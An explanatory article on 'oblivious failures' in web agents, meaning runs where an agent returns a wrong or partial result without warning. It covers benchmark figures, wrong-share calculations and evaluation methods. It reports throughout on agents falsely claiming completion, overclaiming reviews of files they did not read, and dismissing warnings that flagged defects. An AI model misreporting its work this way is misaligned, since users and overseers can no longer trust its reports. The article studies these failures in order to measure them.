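# Oblivious failures in web agents: wrong or partial answers given without warning

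## What an oblivious failure is

A web agent is a language model that carries out a user's request by reading web pages and acting on them, for example by clicking, typing and moving from page to page. An oblivious failure is a run in which the agent gives a wrong or partial result, or takes a wrong action, without warning the user, so the task appears to be finished. Abuelsaad, Akkil and colleagues at Emergence AI introduced the term in July 2024 in *Agent-E*, the paper that presented their web agent of that name.

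### How a web agent works

A run begins with a request in ordinary language and a browser open at some page. The agent needs a description of that page, and three sources are common: the DOM, which is the browser's internal tree of everything on the page; the accessibility tree, a smaller version that browsers also supply to screen readers; and a screenshot. Each can leave something out. The DOM of YouTube's home page is about 800,000 tokens long (tokens are the pieces of text a language model reads), so developers prune such trees before giving them to the model. A screenshot shows only the part of the page visible in the window.

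The model then chooses an action. He, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *WebVoyager*, gave their agent seven: click, type into a box, scroll, wait, go back, jump to a search engine, or answer. The browser carries out the action, the page changes, and the agent observes it again. He and colleagues write the loop like this:

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ, I)

aₜ = M(cₜ)

oₜ₊₁ = E(oₜ, aₜ)

Here I is the user's request, oₜ is what the agent observes at step t, and aₜ is the action it takes. M is the model, and E is the environment, meaning the browser and the website behind it. The context cₜ is the model's only input at step t. It is smaller than the formula suggests because He and colleagues kept only the three most recent observations, along with all of the agent's thoughts and actions. By the tenth step, the model's only record of the first seven pages is what it wrote about them at the time.

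The loop stops when the model chooses the answer action or when the run reaches its limit, which was 15 steps in these experiments. The answer is the agent's completion report, the action or message with which it declares the run finished, and the agent alone decides when to issue it. The request I is in the context at every step, so the model can check its answer against the request, but the loop doesn't require it to. An agent that types in a date, receives a page of flights and reports one of them has run the loop correctly, even if the flights are for a different date.

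In *DevicesWorld* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work across several devices, the agents that left a wrong final state had failed to distinguish between sending an action, seeing a plausible interface, and achieving the result. The agent's loop routinely provides evidence of the first two, but the agent has to check separately that the result exists.

Developers can build in the missing comparison. Agent-E has a planner that breaks the task into steps and a navigation agent that carries them out in the browser. The planner is instructed to verify results by asking questions where necessary, but it still depends on the navigation agent's summary of what happened. *Multimodal Auto Validation For Self-Refinement in Web Agents* (2024) describes adding a validator to Agent-E that judges whether the task is complete and, if it is not, sends back feedback for another attempt. The validator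 made mistakes, but performance still improved significantly.

### Oblivious and self-aware failures

Abuelsaad and colleagues had human evaluators run Agent-E on a set of web tasks and sort its failures into self-aware and oblivious ones. In a self-aware failure, the agent says in its final message that it failed. In one case, it said it could not describe a picture because of its limits in analysing visual content; in another, it said repeated rate-limit errors on GitHub had stopped it. In an oblivious failure, the agent answers wrongly or does the wrong thing without saying so, such as putting the wrong product in a shopping cart. Evaluators could pass a run only if the agent had completed every part of the task, so incomplete answers also counted as failures.

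The distinction matters because the software around an agent can respond when the agent declares a failure. It can start a fallback procedure, notify the user, or ask the user to demonstrate the task so that developers can improve the agent. An undeclared failure triggers none of these responses because the software receives no signal that the agent failed. Agent-E, running on GPT-4-Turbo in 2024, declared only a little over half of its failures.

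Self-aware failures usually had a technical origin: a button the agent could not operate, text locked inside an image, a site that blocks automated visitors. Something stood in the way, and the agent could report it. For oblivious failures Abuelsaad and colleagues name other causes:

- The agent overlooks part of the request and gives an answer that meets only the rest.
- The site resets a date that the agent has entered, and the agent does not notice.
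- The agent leaves a site's advanced search unused when the task calls for it.
- The agent assumes that the site's search is perfect and that every result fits the request.

None of these has to produce an error message. He and his colleagues had seen similar behavior in their own agent. When asked for the cheapest product, it might return a cheap one already on the screen without sorting the list first. They also point out that typing into the wrong box is a valid action, so the browser accepts it and the run continues towards a wrong answer.

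### One request, five outcomes

A traveller might ask a web agent to find a one-way flight from Dublin to Athens for one adult on 30 December and analyse the price graph for the next two months. The price graph is a Google Flights feature that, according to Google, lets users explore fare trends by month or week.

The request is a test item from the WebVoyager benchmark, which shares its name with the agent that He and colleagues built. The benchmark has 643 tasks on 15 live websites, including Amazon, Booking, GitHub and Google Flights. He and colleagues rewrote some tasks from an older collection, prompted GPT-4 Turbo to generate more, and checked the results by hand. Only 22.3% of the tasks have a fixed reference answer. For the others, including any that depend on current fares, the benchmark lists examples of acceptable answers, and a person or a language model (an LLM judge) must decide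 whether the run succeeded.

The table sets out five ways in which a run on the flight request can end, with invented examples.

| Outcome | What the final message contains | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | A one-way flight on 30 December with its fare, and an account of how fares move over the two months | Success |
| Failed and said so | A statement that the site would not load and that there is no result | Self-aware failure |
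| Wrong without warning | A fare for another date, or a return fare, presented as the one requested | Oblivious failure |
| Partial without warning | The right flight, and not a word about the price graph | Oblivious failure |
| Partial with the gap disclosed | The right flight, and a statement that the agent did not get as far as the price graph | Self-aware failure |

He and colleagues document real examples of the less obvious rows. On Google Flights, their agent, running on GPT-4o, failed to select the one-way option because it mistakenly assumed that entering a departure date was enough. On Coursera, the task was to report the length of a course and its number of quizzes. The agent answered that the first module had three quizzes and left out the other modules. On BBC News, it had to find the number of teams in the Scottish Premiership and the start time of Hibernian's latest match.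 It gave the number and said that finding the start time would take further interaction with the website. He and colleagues reasonably count this as an error, because the agent could have found the time by continuing. But a reader of that answer knows the start time is missing, while a reader of the Coursera answer has no reason to doubt the figure of three.

The Dublin to Athens run appears among their examples of success. The agent reports in its final message that the price graph "has been analyzed" and that it shows the trends in fares over the next two months. It gives no fare, no cheapest week and no direction in which prices are moving. A traveller who wanted to know when to fly would call this a partial result without warning. Whether the run succeeded depends on what "analyse" requires, which the task does not specify. Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence WebVoyager*,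 found the same difficulty in other tasks when they audited all 643. For example, when the instruction is to search for the latest preprints on quantum computing, some judges may be satisfied once the agent has started a search, while others expect a preprint in the answer.

High scores on this benchmark therefore need careful interpretation. *Surfer 2* (2025) reports 97.1% for the agent of that name, which solved every task at least once when given ten attempts. Yet Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, built a crude agent that could only run a Google search and open one of the results, and it solved 51 of 100 sampled tasks. Akkil and colleagues rewrote the benchmark with clearer tasks and explicit success criteria. OpenAI's agent Operator scored 68.6% on their version, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported on the original. In October 2026, *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026)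 reported an offline rerun of all 643 tasks that checked what the site's database had recorded. Five models scored 12.8 to 33.1 percentage points below their published live scores. The stricter check excludes supposed successes that left an empty cart or an unsubmitted booking.

### Deception, crashes and refusals

Oblivious failures and deliberate deception both give the user a false impression. In deliberate deception, the agent has registered the failure and reports success anyway, whereas in a typical oblivious failure, it reports falsely because it is mistaken about the state of the page. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) gives examples from tests on versions of familiar sites. On LinkedIn, the agent proceeded as though it had already typed its text, and on the job site Indeed, as though the filter for remote work were already on. In both cases, its actions would have been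 right if the page had been in the state it assumed.

The final message does not show whether the agent missed its failure or hid it. Abuelsaad and colleagues sorted failures by outcome and final message, and did not test what the model had noticed. Some failures also fall between the two. *Multi-step SWE* (November 2026), a study of agents that write software, found that in 52% of failed steps the agent reported the step complete and named no failing check or missing requirement. In many failures, the agent's session contained evidence of the defect. In one run of Claude Fable 5.1, the agent's type checker, a tool that looks for mismatched kinds of data in a program, flagged 11 methods (named blocks of code), and the agent judged them acceptable. It is generous to call that oblivious, but probably too harsh to call it deceptive. The study covered coding agents, but a web agent can also see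 a warning and find a reason to dismiss it.

Crashes and refusals are easier to detect than oblivious failures. In a crash, the browser or other software fails and the run ends without a completion report, which the system running the agent can detect. In a refusal, the agent declines the task or says it cannot find the information, so anyone who reads the message knows the task was not completed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes a failure with no such signal, in which an airline's agent tells a customer that a refund has gone to their card, but the database has no record of it and nobody notices until the damage has built up.

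### Other names for the failure

Researchers have since given overlapping failures several other names. Their definitions differ enough that a rate for one is not a rate for another.

Advani's term is false success, a mismatch between the agent's claim of completion and the actual state of the system. This is narrower than oblivious failure because the agent has to claim completion and a record has to contradict that claim. Advani studied customer-service conversations and tasks in personal apps, where a database shows whether the agent succeeded. The Dublin to Athens request changes no record, so if an agent reported the wrong fare, nothing in a booking database would contradict it. Advani contrasts false success with honest failure, which resembles self-aware failure but also includes handing the customer to a human or asking whether to proceed. When Advani sorted 1,730 failed customer-service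 runs by the wording of their closing messages, 361 fitted neither class cleanly. The models included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) defines a belief failure as a run that the agent declares finished although at least one required change is missing. Yin and colleagues check for missing changes in the website's backend state, which is what its server has recorded. The agent doesn't have to claim success, so a run that ends with the agent admitting the failure can still be a belief failure, while Abuelsaad and colleagues would call the same run self-aware. An oblivious failure also need not be a belief failure. Suppose the task is to mark five invoice emails as read, and the agent marks all five and an unrelated message. Yin and colleagues class this as overreach, since no required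 change is missing. If the agent doesn't mention the extra message, the run is still an oblivious failure, because the agent has taken a wrong action.

"Premature termination" is the least reliable of the names because papers use it for nearly opposite things. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) uses it for stopping before the required end conditions hold, regardless of what the agent reports. *See and Remember* (2026) uses it for cases where the agent fails to navigate a site and then declines to answer or returns nothing. An agent that writes "I cannot find the information" fits the second definition, and its failure is self-aware.

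"Hallucinated answer" has a wide sense and a narrow one. He et al. use "hallucination" for answers that look right but aren't, including those where the agent has skipped a requirement. *See and Remember* limits the term to facts that are false or absent from the page, and classifies faulty reasoning from the right source separately. If an agent reads a genuine fare for 29 December and reports it as the fare for the 30th, it has hallucinated in the wide sense, but in the narrow sense it has misattributed a real fact.

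Another term, unfaithful work report, applies to coding agents. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies single claims within a report, whereas the other terms apply to whole runs. Of the unfaithful claims, 235 (69.3%) overstated the success of the task. The largest group of these, 110 claims, overstated how complete the work was. One agent reported "Done" after pushing its changes to a branch in the main repository, but the pull request it was supposed to update tracked a different branch, in a contributor's copy of the project.

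## Counting oblivious failures

Oblivious failures look like successes in an agent's final messages, so to count them, an evaluator has to find out separately what happened in each run and compare that with what the agent reported. The steps are simple, and most of them keep the agent's report from influencing the evaluator's judgment.

### Sorting the runs

1. Write down, before any run starts, what will count as success.
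2. Give the agent the request but not the criterion, so that it works on the task and cannot aim at the test.
3. Save the completion report, together with a recording of the run or the website's final state.
4. Decide from the saved evidence whether the run met the criterion. The agent's statement that it has finished goes into the data, but it has no weight as proof.
5. Compare the verdict with the report. A run that met the criterion is a success. For a run that missed it, the report decides between self-aware and oblivious failure.

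*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this procedure in a test of simulated robots. The agent ends an attempt with a command that includes a yes-or-no field for whether it succeeded. A hidden program then checks the outcome in the simulation, usually the objects' final positions, without showing the agent the result. Requests for information are harder to check because the answer is part of the completion report, so the evaluator has to compare it with what the website showed at the time.

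Evaluators need to set the criterion for success before they read the agent's answer. In the Dublin to Athens run described earlier, for example, the agent reported no fares and gave no warning. An evaluator who had already decided that an analysis must at least say which weeks are cheaper would count this as an oblivious failure, but one without a criterion could easily let it pass. Evaluators also need a recording of the fares, because they may change by the next morning.

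Some runs don't fit the three labels. An agent may reach its limit on steps or time before it reports anything, and such a run should be counted separately. An agent may also do the job but report failure, as GPT-6 Astra did in one of its 75 robot attempts. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 300 tasks on 20 web applications, describes two more cases that are hard to label. In the first, two of Google's Gemma models had to give the closing date and status of a sales deal. Both facts were on the screen, but both models ended the run without answering. They had declared the task finished, so the failure is oblivious by definition, although a user would notice an empty reply at once. In the second, Claude Opus 5.5 had to publish a page called "my summer vacation", concluded that it didn't exist, and stopped. The other agents found the page and published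 it. Opus 5.5's failure is self-aware because the user learns that the page is still unpublished, but the explanation is false.

Evaluators can separate such cases with finer labels. *AgentHeal* (2026), which tests web agents that run into access barriers, uses "honest report" only for an agent that correctly explains why it could not reach any acceptable source. An agent that gives up when it could have reached an acceptable alternative is labelled "premature abort". A third label covers partial answers that name the missing part, and a fourth covers answers to a related but different question. The fourth would apply to a fare for 29 December reported as the fare for the 30th.

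### What a success rate leaves out

Most publications report only the share of runs that succeed. They don't divide the failures into self-aware ones, which the agent declares, and oblivious ones, which it doesn't. Agent-E succeeded on 73.1% of runs and failed on the other 26.9%. That success rate is consistent with anywhere from none to 26.9% of its completion reports being wrong, depending on how many of its failures it declared.

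A person who receives completion reports wants to know how many of them to disbelieve. That figure is the wrong share of completion reports, meaning the fraction of runs declared finished that in fact failed:

wrong share = O / (S + O)

Self-aware failures drop out of the formula because they arrive with a warning. S should include only successes that the agent reported as finished.

An agent can lower its wrong share by giving up more often, so the figure is of little use without the success rate. Suppose one agent completes 73 of 100 requests and wrongly reports the other 27 as done, while another completes 50 and reports failure on the other 50. The second agent has a wrong share of zero, compared with 27% for the first, but it completes about a third fewer requests. Which agent is better depends on how much harm a wrong report does. A traveller given the wrong fare may lose only a few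 minutes if the fare is shown again before payment, but a hotel booked on the wrong night does more harm.

### Agent-E, site by site

Abuelsaad and colleagues divided the 643 WebVoyager tasks among five human evaluators, who ran 125 to 130 tasks each. Both of Agent-E's components used GPT-4-Turbo. The evaluators wrote a reason for every failure they recorded. The wrong shares in the last column are calculated from the published percentages.

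| Website | Success (%) | Self-aware failure (%) | Oblivious failure (%) | Wrong share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking.com | 27.3 | 4.5 | 68.2 | 71 |
| arXiv | 62.8 | 18.6 | 18.6 | 23 |
| BBC News | 73.8 | 9.6 | 16.6 | 18 |
| Apple | 74.4 | 9.3 | 16.3 | 18 |
| Amazon | 70.7 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 17 |
| Google Flights | 35.7 | 57.1 | 7.1 | 17 |
| Allrecipes | 71.1 | 17.8 | 11.1 | 14 |
| ESPN | 77.3 | 13.6 | 9.1 | 11 |
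| Coursera | 85.7 | 4.8 | 9.5 | 10 |
| GitHub | 82.9 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 6 |
| Hugging Face | 81.0 | 14.3 | 4.7 | 5 |
| Google Search | 90.7 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 5 |
| Cambridge Dictionary | 81.4 | 16.2 | 2.4 | 3 |
| Wolfram Alpha | 95.7 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2 |
| Google Maps | 87.8 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 |
| All 643 tasks | 73.1 | 14.1 | 12.8 | 15 |

Overall, 73.1% of tasks succeeded and 12.8% ended in oblivious failure, so 14.9% of completion reports (12.8 / (73.1 + 12.8)), or about one in seven, were wrong. Very few sites were close to that average. Booking.com supplied 7% of the tasks but about 30 of the roughly 82 oblivious failures. Without it, the share of wrong reports falls to 10%.

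Agent-E has a low success rate on both Booking.com and Google Flights, but its failures on Booking.com usually mislead the user, while those on Google Flights are usually declared and so are only a nuisance. The Booking.com percentages correspond to 12 successes, 2 declared failures and 30 undeclared failures in 44 tasks, so five of every seven completion reports were wrong. On Google Flights, there were 15 successes, 24 declared failures and 3 undeclared failures in 42 tasks, so one in six completion reports was wrong. Agent-E declared eight of every nine failures on Google Flights, even though the silent date reset occurs on that site.

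Abuelsaad and colleagues don't explain the contrast. One clue is that Agent-E called its model 54 times per task on Google Flights, compared with 36 on Booking.com and 25 on average. Since self-aware failures tended to follow technical obstacles and repeated attempts, the agent probably kept failing to operate the controls on Google Flights until it gave up. On Booking.com, it may more often have reached a list of hotels and picked one that met only part of the request. This explanation is a guess, and testing it would require recordings of the runs.

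With 40 to 46 tasks per site, the rates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the wrong share, roughly the range of true rates compatible with the counts, is 56% to 83% on Booking.com and 6% to 39% on Google Flights. These intervals don't overlap, so the counts support a difference between the two sites, but they don't support most other comparisons in the table. The 18% for BBC News comes from seven wrong reports, and the 5% for Google Search from two. Google Maps had no wrong reports among 36 completion reports, which is still compatible with a true rate of almost 10%. For all 643 tasks together, the interval is 12% to 18%.

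These intervals account only for sampling error, and they treat the tasks as independent. But tasks on one site share the same calendar and filters, so a single misunderstanding can cause many failures. Each task had only one evaluator, and nobody measured how often a second evaluator would have classified the same run differently. Abuelsaad and colleagues counted CAPTCHAs (tests meant to keep out automated visitors) and site outages as failures. An agent can easily report those, so they probably raise the number of self-aware failures, but they don't change the share of tasks answered wrongly.

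### An experiment with no admitted failures

A much smaller experiment from 2026 found no declared failures. One person ran a browser agent 160 times on four short tasks, using two openly available models. A program checked the final page against a condition set in advance and hidden from the agent. The table gives the number of oblivious failures in each set of 20 runs.

| Task | Mistral Small | gpt-oss-120b |
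|---|---|---|
| Login | 0 | 0 |
| Element count | 18 | 20 |
| Dynamic controls | 20 | 19 |
| Delete to one | 12 | 2 |

That makes 91 oblivious failures. Another five runs, all by Mistral Small on the deletion task, reached the step limit without a report, and the remaining 64 succeeded. Of the 155 runs that ended with a report, 59% were therefore oblivious failures, but this figure depends heavily on the mix of tasks. It would have been zero with the login task alone and close to 80% without it. gpt-oss-120b did slightly worse than Mistral Small at counting and far better at deleting, so the better choice between them also depends on the task.

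An earlier series in the same project used Llama 3.3 70B on the login task. A run succeeded if the page showed a "Logout" link at the end. In a typical failed run, the agent entered the username and password, clicked the login button and was logged in. It noted that the "Logout" link proved this, then clicked the link, which logged it out. The "Login" link came back, and the agent cited it in its completion report as evidence of a successful login. The agent had read the page correctly at every step, but it kept acting after correctly concluding that it had logged in. No error message appeared at any point.

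The agent gave a wrong or partial answer without warning in 34 of 89 runs, or 38%. With the same code and prompt, the rate in individual sessions ranged from 10% to 60%. The experimenter took this as a sign that the rate itself was unstable, but chance alone would explain it. Most sessions had only ten runs, and if the true rate is 38%, sessions of that size will regularly produce anywhere from one to six failures. Either way, ten runs of a task provide very little information about how often an agent fails at it.

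In one variation, the experimenter added three harmless links at the top of the page, so that "Logout" was no longer first in the agent's list of elements, and the failures disappeared in 26 runs. The agent had presumably not become better at knowing when to stop, but its extra click, if it still made one, no longer did any damage. In another variation, the experimenter cleared the browser's cookies halfway through the login and forced the page to reload. Mistral Small reported that the login page had returned in 18 of 20 runs. It had not reported its failures in the undisturbed runs, so it was capable of reporting a failure when the evidence was clearly visible. This fits Agent-E's pattern, in which obstacles produced declared failures.

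The experiment can't establish a general rate of oblivious failures. It covers four tasks and small open models, and nobody else has repeated it. The experimenter found five measurement errors, including a leak that warned the agent of a planned disruption at the step where it would otherwise have failed. The company hosting Llama 3.3 70B has since withdrawn it, so the experimenter couldn't extend the login series.

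### What makes the labels trustworthy

Mistakes in scoring individual runs carry over into the count of oblivious failures. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) audited 150 public runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures and found 15.3% of those verdicts wrong. In most of these cases the evaluator had rejected a valid result, and in the rest the task itself was broken. If the agent reported a valid result as finished and the evaluator rejected it, the run looks the same as an oblivious failure. For an agent with 70 successes and 20 apparent oblivious failures, 22% of those 90 runs appear to be wrong. If three of the failures were really successes, the share is 19%.

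Marking a failure as a success is the worse mistake when counting oblivious failures, because they are the failures most likely to pass for successes. The makers of Browser Use, a widely used web agent, manually checked the WebVoyager runs that their automatic evaluator had marked as failures or unknown. As Akkil and colleagues point out, they did not check the runs marked as successes. Such a review can only raise the success rate, because it corrects good runs that the evaluator rejected and misses any oblivious failures it accepted.

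Akkil and colleagues found 11 kinds of methodological problem in WebVoyager and in how people had used it. Their revised benchmark, Emergence WebVoyager, published in March 2026, has 535 tasks and sets rules to address the main problems.

More than 75 of the original tasks contain fixed dates, many now in the past. Abuelsaad and colleagues added eight months to the expired dates, while many other evaluators did not say how they handled them. The choice affects the difficulty, since an agent may have to click through a calendar month by month. The Dublin to Athens flight on 30 December is less than four weeks away for an agent that starts on 5 December, but almost a year away for one that starts in January. In the revised benchmark, a script sets each date a certain number of days after the run. For example, a hotel stay might begin 20 days later.

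**Criteria.** Every task comes with written guidelines for success and failure, which list acceptable variations in the answer and any steps the agent must take. The task also names the website, so an agent that finds the right recipe on another site has failed. The original benchmark did not specify whether this counted as a failure.

Two researchers judge each run independently. They agreed in 95.9% of cases, which would mean about 22 disagreements over the 535 tasks. That agreement rate is good for live websites, but the 4.1% disagreement rate is larger than some of the differences between competing agents. Agreement also measures only consistency, since two reviewers who misread the guidelines in the same way will agree on the wrong judgment.

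The evaluator may solve a CAPTCHA for the agent or repeat a run spoiled by a website outage, but may not repeat a run that failed because of the agent's own reasoning, navigation or software. Otherwise, an evaluator could repeat a failed run until it succeeded, and the failure would not be counted.

These rules produced the 68.6% success rate for OpenAI's Operator mentioned earlier, which ranged from 35% on Booking.com to 100% on Apple's site. The 18-point gap between this and OpenAI's own figure of 87% reflects differences in the tasks as well as any lenient marking. OpenAI had left out an unknown number of tasks, and Akkil and colleagues had replaced easy tasks with harder ones. Several of these researchers also work for Emergence AI, which develops its own web agent. Still, the revised figure is more credible because readers can find out what each success consisted of.

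The new benchmark does not separate Operator's declared failures from its undeclared ones. Operator succeeded on 68.6% of tasks, so it could have failed without warning on anywhere from zero to 31% of them. The evaluators already save its final answer for every task, so labeling each failure as declared or undeclared would take little extra work.

### Current models

For the strongest models of late 2026, the best evidence about web agents is still indirect. Kerboua and colleagues tested GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on WebArena-Pro in November 2026, and each completed 62.3% of the tasks. They did not separate declared from undeclared failures, but their figures put an upper limit on the undeclared ones. Each model failed 113 of 300 tasks, and only nine of the failed runs for GPT 6.1 Sol and four for Opus 5.5 ended at the step limit. If every other failed run had ended in a false completion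 report, such reports would make up 36% of the GPT 6.1 Sol runs that ended before the limit and 37% of the Opus 5.5 runs. The true figures must be lower, since some runs ended with a refusal, a question to the user, or an admission of failure. In one task, GPT 6.1 Sol had to create six files in an online drive and said in its final answer that one was still missing. The published results do not show how much lower the true figures are.

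Yang, Proehl and colleagues (2026) come closer to this distinction in *LifeVal*. They work at OpenAI and tested five of its models on 169 everyday tasks, such as managing money or arranging a move, mostly on simulated websites. They count incorrect information or recommendations separately from runs in which the model reported that it could not find or verify something. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, made such reports more often than its predecessors, but there is little sign that they have replaced wrong answers, since incorrect information was the most stable kind of failure from one model to the next.

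Studies of other kinds of work report the full split. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) ran an agent based on Qwen3.7-plus on 361 desktop tasks. *EngiWorld* (2026) covers professional engineering software and counts only runs that scored zero as failures. The table shows both sets of results alongside those of Lyu and colleagues for robots.

| Source and work | Model | Correct completion reports | Failures reported as success or completion | Failures declared | Failures without a report | Wrong share |
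|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues, robots | GPT-6 Astra | 54 | 3 | 14 | 3 | 5% |
| Lyu and colleagues, robots | Claude Opus 5, shared test software | 36 | 13 | 14 | 11 | 27% |
| Lyu and colleagues, robots | Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 30 | 11 | 12 | 18 | 27% |
| Kumar and colleagues, desktop | Qwen3.7-plus | 267 | 64 | 0 | 7 | 19% |
| *EngiWorld*, engineering | GPT-5.6 Sol | not given | 162 | 0 | 24 | unknown |
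| *EngiWorld*, engineering | Claude Opus 5 | not given | 124 | 2 | 41 | unknown |
| *EngiWorld*, engineering | Gemini 3.7 Flash | not given | 90 | 0 | 134 | unknown |

The desktop row shows why S in the formula should exclude unreported successes. The Qwen agent succeeded on 290 tasks but claimed completion on only 267 of them. Its wrong share is therefore 64 of 331 claims, or 19%, whereas using 290 would give 18%. The row also shows that a better agent can have a lower wrong share without reporting any of its failures. On the same tasks, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a much weaker open model, was wrong in 55% of its completion claims. The Qwen agent's share was much lower mainly because it failed far less often, but it never reported the failures it did have.

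Claude Opus 5 declared about a third of its failures with the robots and 2 of 167 in engineering software. This may be partly because Lyu and colleagues required the agent to state in its closing command whether it had succeeded. Having the option to declare failure is evidently not enough, since Kumar and colleagues gave their agent a command for that purpose and it never used it in about 9,100 calls to the model. The tasks differ too much to show whether the requirement explains the gap, and the robot counts are small. GPT-6 Astra's three wrong reports in 57 are compatible with a true rate between 2% and 14%.

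Agents working on files and software also disclose some failures and not others. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended with a false claim of a full review or with no mention of the gap. In *Multi-step SWE*, the coding study from November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 reported gaps in 68% of its failed steps and Claude Fable 5.1 in 52%, while no other model exceeded 37%. Models of the same generation can evidently differ a great deal in how often they report gaps, which is a reason to measure the rate for each one.

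The website matters at least as much as the model. Yin and colleagues found wrong shares of 54% or more for every agent they tested, but on sites they had deliberately made to misbehave. False reports were rare in *AutoformBench* (2026), where agents write mathematics in the proof language Lean. Of 2,969 final reports on whether the agent had solved its problem, 2,959 agreed with an independent check, and the other ten falsely claimed success. Lean comes with a program that accepts or rejects proofs, so an agent can check much of its work before it reports, whereas a flight search has no comparable check.

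## Turning the request into conditions that can be checked

To check its answer against a request, an agent must first break the request into conditions it can check separately, such as a date, a price limit or a number of items. If it loses one of these conditions, it can check all the others and still return a wrong answer without warning.

### How conditions get lost

Agents sometimes leave a condition out of their plan. Xue and colleagues asked agents for the lowest-priced Samsung or LG computer monitors between 27 and 32 inches with a 4K IPS display. Three agents tried to cover all of these conditions with a single loosely worded search. A shop's search box accepts such a query but may not sort by price or apply the size limits.

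An agent may also weaken a condition, for example by settling for a cheap product instead of the cheapest. Browser Use was asked to find the most recent full-time health and safety jobs, but it named one from an unsorted list and called it the most recent. Dropping even one word can weaken a condition. *DYNAREV* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for ancient Chinese objects "dated entirely to 2000 BCE or earlier". If a rewritten request drops "entirely", an object dated 2100–1900 BCE seems to qualify, although part of that range is too late.

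Over a long run, an agent can forget a condition it was given earlier. In *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025) split each of 56 tasks into two parts and put unrelated work between them in the agent's history. The second part left out a detail that the agent had to recall from the first. Without the unrelated work, GPT-4.1 succeeded in 44.4% of runs and o4-mini in 46.2%. With a history of 150,000 tokens, the rates fell to 2.7% and 21.2%. One task was to find cruises from Miami to the Bahamas on Carnival's website. The agent remembered the website but not the route, ran a general cruise search and ended the task. Across the experiment, Claude 3.7 ended 16.4% of its runs with required steps missing, compared with 2.7% for o4-mini. Some of these runs ended because the agent wrongly concluded that the task was impossible, so not all of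 them were oblivious failures.

The experiment is harsher than most web tasks, where the whole request stays in the model's input at every step. The Dublin to Athens request is a single sentence, so an agent is more likely to overlook part of it than to forget it. Forgetting is a bigger risk when the user spreads the conditions over a conversation or the task has many stages. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes web agents that stop enforcing a condition such as "new only" because it has dropped out of the context or later subgoals have overwritten it.

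Agents may follow prohibitions less reliably than other instructions. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a Mistral Large model's compliance with one prohibition fell from 73% at turn 5 of a conversation to 20% at turn 25, while it still carried out every required action. The pattern is less general than the title suggests, because the model's compliance with three of the other four prohibitions was still at least 87% at turn 25. Even so, a developer could sensibly restate "no overnight flights" as "departs and lands on the same day", which gives the agent something to look for on the page.

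### The flight request as seven conditions

The Dublin to Athens request contains seven conditions. The table gives the evidence that would settle each one.

| Condition | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|
| One-way | The results page shows "One way" as the trip type, and the fare includes no return flight |
| From Dublin | The chosen flight departs from Dublin airport (DUB) |
| To Athens | The chosen flight arrives at Athens airport (ATH) |
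| One adult | The results page shows one adult as the passenger count, and the fare is for one person |
| 30 December | The chosen flight's own details give 30 December as the departure date, in the intended year |
| Price graph | The graph is open for this route and trip type, and the answer reports what it shows |
| Next two months | The dates along the graph cover the whole period, and so does the answer |

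The site displays nearly all of this evidence after the search. The agent's memory of typing "30 December" is not enough to confirm the date. *STRUCTUREDAGENT* (2026), which presents a planning method for web agents, has a similar rule for evaluating runs. A search for "size 6" does not show that the results are in size 6, so the specific value has to appear in what the agent observed, in its actions or in its notes. Accepting notes is lenient, since an agent that has misread a page will also write a wrong note.

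The request leaves open both what "analyse" means and when the "next two months" begin. They could start on the day of the run or on 30 December. For a run on 5 December, the period would end in early February on the first reading and at the end of February on the second. An agent that writes the conditions down has to choose a reading and can then tell the user which one it chose.

### Which conditions agents miss

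In April 2025, Xue and colleagues published Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. They left out tasks with ambiguous instructions and told the agents not to use Google Search, so the agents had to work with each site's own controls. At least two people labelled every run. OpenAI's Operator succeeded on 61.3% of the tasks and Claude Computer Use 3.7 on 56.3%, while four other agents scored between 28% and 31%.

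Xue and colleagues then classified the errors by hand. Filter and sorting errors, in which the agent applies the wrong filter or sort order or fails to apply one, made up 57.7% of Operator's errors. Navigation errors, in which it strays from the intended path through the site, made up 19.6%. The remaining 22.7% were incomplete steps, such as filling in a form without pressing "Submit", complete misunderstandings of the task, and rare cases that fit no other category.

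Operator often failed on numbers and times. Asked to browse used Mercedes-Benz cars from model years 2004 to 2012, it set the filter to 2001 to 2012. In another task, it had to find United or American flights from London to New York that arrived between 8 and 11 in the evening, and it failed to set the time slider correctly. Either error can leave a page full of plausible results, which makes an oblivious failure likely. The category includes both losing a condition and failing to enter it, since an agent may understand a time limit and still be unable to drag a slider to the right place. The published shares don't separate these two problems, and they don't show how many of the failures Operator told the user about.

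Unlike the other agents, Operator habitually rechecked the requirements. When it had to list men's black blazers in size M on Uniqlo's site, it clicked on blue by mistake, noticed the error and corrected it. The other agents frequently neglected requirements and often claimed to have met conditions that they had not met. Browser Use, for example, presented cars in Wisconsin and California as being near Kentwood, Michigan.

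Besides rechecking, Operator made better use of filters and explored each site more thoroughly, so any of these could have contributed to its higher success rate. On the tasks it completed, it took 2.6 times as many steps as a person, and difficult tasks could take it up to 44 minutes.

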